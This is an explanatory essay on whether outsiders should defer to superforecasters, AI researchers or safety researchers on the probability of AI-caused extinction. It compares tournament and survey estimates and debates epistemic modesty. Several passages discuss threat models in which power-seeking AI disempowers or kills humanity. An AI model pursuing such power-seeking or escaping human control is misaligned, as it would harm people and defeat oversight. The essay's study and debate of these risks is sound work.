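# Should we defer to experts and superforecasters on AI risk estimates?

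## The argument for deferring and the estimates in dispute

Many people who work on AI or forecasting have estimated the chance that AI will kill most or all of humanity, or permanently take control of the future from humans. Their estimates range from well under 1% to above 95%. Nobody can check them against past cases, because nothing of the kind has happened. Most people who come across these estimates have no training in machine learning, so they have to decide whose to use.

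The low estimates have come mostly from surveyed machine-learning researchers and from superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The high estimates have come mostly from people who work on AI safety and from the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some readers conclude that people with high estimates should defer to those with low ones. To defer is to move your own probability toward someone else's because of who they are, apart from the arguments they give.

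The estimates are for several different events. In the forecasting studies below, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. Other surveys also count permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Anyone consistent should give this broader event a higher probability than extinction alone.

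### The argument in premises

The case for deferring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superforecasters and AI researchers are more accurate, or better informed, than the people who give high estimates.
2. Their probabilities of AI catastrophe are much lower than the rationalists'.
3. An outsider cannot judge the arguments about AI risk better than these groups can.
4. So the outsider should adopt roughly their number.

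One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, concluded from the 2022 tournament that "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk" (existential risk). His reason was that superforecasters had predicted better than domain experts in the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of the tournament written with its organisers, is more guarded. She writes that if one of the tournament's measures of skill does track accuracy, "it would justify giving more weight" to the people who scored well on it, and those people gave lower estimates.

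The first premise combines knowledge of the subject with a record of accuracy, but different groups have these qualifications. AI researchers know the subject but were not selected for accuracy, and superforecasters earned their record on other subjects. In 2022 the two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, so an outsider who accepts every premise still has to choose which group to defer to.

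The third premise is easiest to believe about oneself before doing any reading. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes coming to the subject as a self-declared non-expert who had always worried more about climate change. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts this among his "layer-1 arguments", the objections that occur to people when they first think about the subject and that have long had standard replies. His experience is some evidence for the premise, at least for people who have read nothing. Gowers then read and weighed the replies himself rather than adopting someone else's estimate, and ended up too uncertain to urge a position on anyone. Defenders of modest epistemology,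 the view that one should rarely depart from the consensus of comparably competent people, think that even an outsider who has done this usually should not overrule a specialist.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues against deferring to anyone. She calls a probability of AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters on this question "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". If they are right, the superforecasters' figure is also a hunch, so a reader cannot use this objection to dismiss a safety researcher's 25% while relying on a superforecaster's 0.4%.

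### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical and economic events. Tetlock's team called the top 2% "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes both people from that top 2% and people with a record of high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

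Forecasting accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions that resolve within a year or two, the average score separates skill from luck fairly well. Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be scored in time to inform decisions.

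The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. (Hadshar's summary reverses these two figures, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) Participants first forecast alone, then debated the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's written case. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

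That last condition is the core of reciprocal scoring, which the institute used because the outcomes aren't yet known. For every question beyond 2030, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. For example, a participant might give 8% herself and predict a median of 3% for the superforecasters and 10% for the experts. If the actual medians are 2% and 12%, she scores well, although nobody will know for decades whether 8% was a good estimate. The hope is that people who are trying to be accurate, and who expect the same of others, will predict others best by thinking hard about the truth. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do over eighty years.

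In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts made that cut. But the superforecasters' higher scores may partly reflect how well they know one another, as Hadshar also points out. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. If the scores partly measure familiarity with colleagues, they are weak support for premise 1.

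The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates of the risk of disaster from all causes by 2100. Experts gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, where the median AI expert gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Only about 30 experts contributed to the AI medians, so recruiting a few different ones could have changed the results considerably.

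Part of this gap was about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, the institute told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100 and was 7% for 2200. A reader who now regards such AI by 2070 as close to certain, and who trusts superforecasters, should start from their 1% rather than their 0.38%, because the lower figure includes doubt about whether such AI will arrive by then.

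The rest of the gap came from disagreement about what an advanced AI could and would do. Teams with low estimates stressed the logistical difficulty of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would gain little by hunting down, and they expected humans to defend themselves. Teams with high estimates listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. The point about remote places is mainly a reason to doubt extinction. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a tenth of humanity would die, and in both groups the median estimate for such a catastrophe was several times the median for extinction.

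Few participants changed their minds after discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks of structured argument in spring 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports median estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. These well-informed people remained more than a hundredfold apart, although the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project. The persistent gap gives the outsider in premise 3 some excuse for not settling the question quickly, but it also makes it harder to believe that either side has simply seen what the other has missed.

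Estimates of very small probabilities are also less reliable than their precision suggests. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was about 5%, but it fell to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and are presumably less affected by the format of the question, but the institute did not run the same comparison on the tournament's participants.

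Low estimates also did not mean that respondents considered AI a low priority. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### What larger groups of AI researchers have answered

The most widely quoted expert figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts sends to people who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023, 2,778 people responded. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question asked about this happening through human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more probable, which suggests that many respondents had no settled number in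 mind and were influenced by the wording. Some researchers object to the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts recurring questions to a few hundred experts from industry, academia and policy, and to superforecasters and the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe. It described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*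 reports that the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow future, 10% in the rapid one, and 5% without any assumption about speed.

A person who defers to this panel can still arrive at anything between 2% and 10%, depending on how fast they expect AI to progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in late 2025 the panel's experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance on average. Anyone who has since come to think that scenario more likely should move up from 5% toward 10%, and would still be deferring to the experts. The experts' disagreement about the catastrophe figures was largely about how society would react. Some expected smaller disasters to force protective rules into place before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

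The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. The superforecasters' low estimates for extinction therefore do not come from a general habit of dismissing AI risk.

Language models are now another candidate for deference. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark, and in September the institute began publishing risk estimates from four leading language models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts their combined probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the human experts' figure. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Still, anyone who defers to superforecasters purely because of their record on short-range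 questions has to explain why the models, with a comparable record, should be given no weight.

### The high estimates

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a questionnaire and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because some answers were very high. The respondents are informed, but they are also self-selected, because they chose their careers believing the danger was serious.

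Yudkowsky's estimate is well above theirs. Shendruk lists his probability of extinction as over 95%. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim about what follows if somebody builds a superhuman AI. An overall figure above 95% therefore also depends on a judgement that nobody will stop the builders, which is a political forecast and has little to do with computer science.

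In 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies, and one in government, began publishing estimates on this side of the dispute. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added, as Common Dreams reported, that "the risk from present models is low"; his estimate is about future systems. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" and says he is not claiming precision. He chose 50% because he thinks several basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will remain so until it is too late. His estimate differs in kind from a superforecaster's 0.38% because it expresses how open he thinks the question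 is, and someone who defers to it is mainly deferring to that judgment.

Others have given warnings without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results. Someone could sign that statement whether they put the risk at 2% or 60%, so it doesn't show how likely the signatories think this outcome is.

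| Group or person | Date | Event | Horizon | Median, or own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) |
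| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% |
| ESPAI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | 5% or 10%, by wording |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Extinction from AI | None stated | About 50% |
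| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Listed September 2026 | Extinction from AI | None stated | Over 95% |

Estimates in a list like this can differ more because of definitions than because of real disagreement. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study, 272 experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. That sounds far more alarming than anything from LEAP, but the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

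Where the events do match, premise 2 holds for superforecasters but only partly for experts. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.03% probability of extinction from AI by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is more than 300 times as high for a much shorter period, and it is also far above the 1.1% by 2050 that AI experts gave in the same tournament. But Hubinger is a domain expert by any ordinary standard, and so is Irving. People who speak up in public are not a representative sample of their profession, and the median expert on the LEAP panel remains at 5%. Even so, experts no longer all give low estimates, so an outsider who decides to defer to them still has to choose which estimate to use.

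## How to check whether a group has earned deference

An outsider who can't settle the arguments about AI risk can still check the people who make them. The outsider can look at how well a group has predicted AI progress so far, and whether forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions tend to hold a particular view of the long-range risk. They can also check who answered the surveys, how respondents understood the questions, and whether people with low estimates have engaged with the case for high ones.

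### The record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025, reports how the participants did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on the four questions about AI performance on tests.

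| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but still did poorly. If we treat each as a yes-or-no question and apply the Brier rule, where lower is better, the superforecasters' figures average 0.82 and the experts' average 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

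Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Climate technology seems to be part of the reason. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts overestimated it more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

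Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both groups were also far more accurate than educated members of the public. But premise 1 requires superforecasters to be more accurate than experts, and on AI they were less accurate.

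Early results count more against people who expect slow progress, because a forecast can be proved too late sooner than it can be proved too early. If an AI wins gold in 2025, a forecast of 2035 is immediately wrong, but a forecast of 2030 can't be proved too early until 2030. The next large batch of questions resolves that year. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

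More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The leaders of AI companies came closest, expecting only a little too much progress. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he says his own forecasts were too slow too. Few people would defer to the company leaders on AI risk because of this record, partly because the leaders have products to sell and partly because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill people.

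Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

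Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Both groups expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a little over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters also expected AI to improve at forecasting more slowly than it has. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a median superforecaster prediction that AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark by 2028. The experts' median was 2030, but an AI model drew level with superforecasters in July 2026.

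The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction dates from October 2022, when they expected slower AI progress than superforecasters do now.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament partly to learn whether accurate short-range forecasters share a view of long-range risks. So far, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 are close to zero, and none is statistically significant. This weakens the argument from reciprocal scores, because participants who were good at predicting one another's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but those who were good at predicting events did not consistently do so.

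The result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. The participants were all fairly good forecasters by ordinary standards, so their skill varied little, and luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score on 38 questions. A real correlation with skill could therefore have gone undetected. For now, neither side can cite these scores in its favour.

Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, has both a strong record and a high estimate of AI risk. Its three founders took three of the top four places on INFER, a public forecasting site, ahead of every superforecaster there. In 2022, eleven members estimated the chance that AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

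Takeover is a broader event than extinction, so comparing this 25% with the superforecasters' 0.38% exaggerates the gap. Two other estimates use more similar definitions. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070. Superforecasters working for Good Judgment, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, gave a 6% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200 on the same assumption.

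Samotsvety's membership may explain some of this difference. Some members joined through social connections, and several had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. The five members who weren't deeply involved in the movement before joining gave lower figures, 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe assuming AGI by 2070, but these were still well above the superforecasters'. One reader pointed out that forecasts on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, implied only 2% to 2.5% at the time. Eli Lifland, who compiled Samotsvety's figures, replied that most people forecasting AI on Metaculus had put little work into the subject, and guessed that fewer than a fifth had done the equivalent of reading one long report on it.

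A reader who wants to follow "good forecasters" therefore has to choose which ones, and can't do so from short-range scores. The same problem arises with AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how these systems' success on traditional questions declines on other kinds of questions.

### Who answered, and what they thought the question was

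In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and had also advertised on blogs and Twitter. During the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who will spend months debating human extinction probably take it more seriously than people who won't, so the experts' 3% for extinction from AI may well be higher than a typical AI researcher would have given. The briefing material could also have influenced answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

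The superforecaster sample also had problems. One participant reported being counted as a superforecaster without being one, and others reported careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how much such answers affected the medians.

AI Impacts avoided some of these problems in its ESPAI survey by inviting every author it could reach from six venues, about 20,000 people in 2023. Only 15% responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the people who reply are likely to be junior or keen to be heard. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it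 would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She argues that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size, and a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Some biases also lower the survey's risk estimates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates.

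Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have filled in a survey to raise the alarm. Some bias is still possible because 85% of those invited did not respond, but an excess of worried respondents doesn't explain the 5%.

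This defence weakens the case for deferring to the survey. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% looks less like a product of expertise. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and concedes that they shift with the wording, and that some respondents may have had outcomes short of extinction in mind. She thinks they are useful mainly because they refute the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

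Grace also responds to the finding that members of the public give far smaller probabilities when asked for odds instead of percentages. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would say 5%. That seems right for most respondents, though it doesn't show that they thought carefully before answering 5%.

The sensitivity to wording is clearest in the questions about automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two medians from the 2023 survey. Respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116, so a reader who defers to "the experts" on timing could defend either date. Some delay would make sense if respondents were thinking about how long employers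 take to adopt a technology, but 69 years seems too long when machines would already be better at every task in every job. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The LEAP panel has had trouble with question wording too. Its first report gave 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the panel's vote is then 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%, which is higher than her own probability of rapid progress.

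The institute corrected its report after readers objected. It defended the format by arguing that researchers can score a prediction of how panellists will vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. So the 23% is a poor guide to how likely experts think rapid progress is, and a poor basis for choosing between the panel's 2% and 10% estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

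Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, raises another objection in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Even the slowest of the panel's scenarios includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, and Bouchard considers the AI it describes to be AGI or close to it. A panellist who expects less than this still has to choose "slow". If Bouchard is right, the panel gave its 2% for a slow future that already has very capable AI, and a sceptic could reasonably go lower.

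### Whether the group knows the arguments

The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen thinks the superforecasters' views on AI risk should move other people's estimates hardly at all. He gives four grounds for deferring to someone:

- They have a visibly good record in exactly the domain in question.
- Their field selects strongly for true beliefs, as mathematics does, because others can check the results.
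- They regularly make arguments that you can follow and find correct, which is a reason to trust them on the conclusions you can't follow.
- They are much cleverer than you, and honest.

Larsen argues that superforecasters meet none of these conditions. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and forecasting tournaments don't select for true beliefs nearly as strongly as mathematics does. The few superforecasters he has talked to seemed reasonable but didn't know much about AI, and they relied on arguments such as the low rate at which new technologies have caused extinction. He thinks past technologies are the wrong comparison because a superintelligent AI would be more like a new and smarter species. He sees no more reason to defer to superforecasters for their intelligence than to people with perfect scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

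One response is to start from the superforecasters' estimate, despite their poor record on AI benchmarks, and adjust it toward the estimates of people who have predicted AI better. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the questions those people got right resemble the one being asked. Being able to predict how fast benchmark scores will rise helps in judging whether AI will kill everyone, but perhaps not much.

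Another reply is that estimating AI risk requires broader knowledge than any one field has. The risk depends on what AI can do, how it is regulated, how quickly companies adopt it, and how governments and armies would respond to a hostile system. AI researchers know most about the technology, while superforecasters may well know more about the politics. Nobody has a track record across all of these areas, so Larsen's demand for a record in exactly the right domain excludes safety researchers as well. People who find no qualified expert may fall back on their own judgment, which has no track record here either.

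Larsen's critics also call his reasoning partly circular, since he judges the superforecasters' arguments by his own view of how to reason about AI, which is part of the dispute. Larsen agrees that he relies on his own views, and says he has to when the reason for deferring would be that someone's arguments are correct. That is reasonable for someone who has studied the subject, but it doesn't help the outsider in premise 3, who can't judge the arguments and has to rely on the record.

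Superforecasters vary in how much they know about the arguments. A former Metaculus employee who often asked them about AI risk found that many were unaware of the case for it and had no interest in hearing it. But others have studied it closely. Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to review *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the case into six premises and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith presents the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

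| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build AI that plans and understands its situation by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: AI that seeks power does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
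| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment. The probabilities of those premises multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They were much less worried about the remaining steps, from a trillion dollars of damage to existential catastrophe, which multiply to 0.5% on their figures and about 25% on his. Underestimating AI progress can't explain why the group's overall estimate is so low, because its members thought advanced AI was more likely than Carlsmith did.

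Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from a largely ethical question, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer on it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on this question with his 95% more than doubles the product of their estimates for each step, to 0.5%. Their own product is also well below the 1% they gave overall. Medians for separate steps don't have to multiply to the median for the whole, and critics of this method argue that splitting a claim into many steps tends to produce numbers that are too low.

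Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but didn't move far toward 1%. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, superforecasters have little track record on questions this long-range, and he had already allowed for the many thoughtful people who think the risk is lower than he does. He accepts that he can't simply ignore the superforecasters' estimates, because if higher ones would have made him more confident, lower ones have to make him less confident. How much less depends on how surprising they were, and he thinks he would have expected them to be lower than his own.

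He also gives a reason to be cautious about judging forecasters by their written arguments, which is how Larsen judges them. Much of the disagreement may be about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know. Good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in this weighing, and a written review might show little of it. A superforecaster who argues badly about AI could therefore still give the more accurate estimate.

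## When a person may overrule a field: Yudkowsky's argument and the case for modesty

Someone who has studied the arguments about AI risk and finds the case for a high estimate convincing still has to decide how much to trust that judgment when most specialists don't share it. Two works from 2017 gave opposite answers to the general question. Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* argued that people should almost always side with the specialists. Yudkowsky's short book *Inadequate Equilibria* argued that an outsider can often tell which fields deserve that trust and may overrule the others.

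### The case for modesty

Lewis drew on the philosophy of peer disagreement, which is about people who are equally informed and equally good at judging a question but still disagree. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defended the equal-weight view, that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a hundred close horse races and disagree about the winner each time. If one of them always sides with herself, she'll conclude that she was right a hundred times and that her friend has poor eyesight, though neither of them ever checked a result. Elga thought she couldn't get evidence that she was the better judge just by siding with herself.

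Thomas Kelly replied in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the evidence itself still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer reads it correctly while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, and the evidence no longer matters once they have shared their estimates. Kelly thinks the peer who read it correctly has good reason to stay closer to 20%. That seems right about who is being reasonable, but it's hard to apply, because the peer who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly.

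Lewis argues for a strong version of the equal-weight view. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, and they have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knows only their estimates and that they are peers should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would do better with the midpoint than by favouring either of them. Adam also knows they are peers, so he should say 60% too. If Adam objects that he has seen the leaves and the outsider hasn't, Lewis answers that the 80% already takes the leaves into account, so Adam would be counting them twice.

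The case for modesty is stronger for larger groups if their members judge independently and don't tend to err in the same direction. The typical error of the group's average then shrinks with the square root of its size, so the average of 100 guesses is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. Machine-learning researchers probably don't meet either condition when they estimate AI risk, since they read the same papers and belong to the same profession.

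Specialists usually know far more than outsiders, and Lewis compares the outsider's opinion to a sundial and the specialist's to an atomic clock. His practical rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone who wants an exception has to answer "How are you better?", and finding a fault in the experts isn't enough. For example, political bias may distort economists' views, but it distorts amateurs' views too, and amateurs know less economics. Even a critic who discredits a whole profession may find that well-read people outside it also reject his view.

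An outsider might also have noticed something the experts missed. Lewis's test is to show it to them and see whether they change their minds. If their views barely change, the point was probably weaker than it looked.

People can defer to others and still think for themselves. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, the probability you would give from your own reading and the one you hold after allowing for everyone else's. A safety researcher could then say that she would put the risk at 30% based on the arguments alone, work on the problem for years, and still bet as if it were 5%. Reporting the first number also keeps other people from counting the same opinions twice when they average estimates.

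Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a rule of modesty this strong, so a person who follows the rule should apparently give it up. Lewis responds by exempting the rule from itself, which he admits is inelegant. The exemption is also awkward for anyone applying his argument to AI risk. If Lewis may trust his own reasoning over that of most specialists on how to form beliefs, he needs to explain why others may not do the same on whether AI is dangerous.

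### Markets and institutions that fall short of them

Yudkowsky begins with efficient markets, where he agrees that people should be modest. His book's preface, which appeared in *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* (2017) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, describes these as markets where smart individuals should generally doubt that they can spot a mispriced asset. If a large company's shares were plainly too cheap, thousands of well-equipped traders could make money by buying them, and their buying would push the price up until the bargain disappeared, so someone who thinks he has found such a bargain is almost certainly wrong.

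This works because people who know better can profit from their knowledge, and their trades correct the error. Traders also find out quickly who was right. If one of these conditions is missing, a mistake can last for years even though many people see it. For example, there is no practical way to bet against house prices, so a minority of optimistic buyers can keep bidding them up while everyone else expects a crash.

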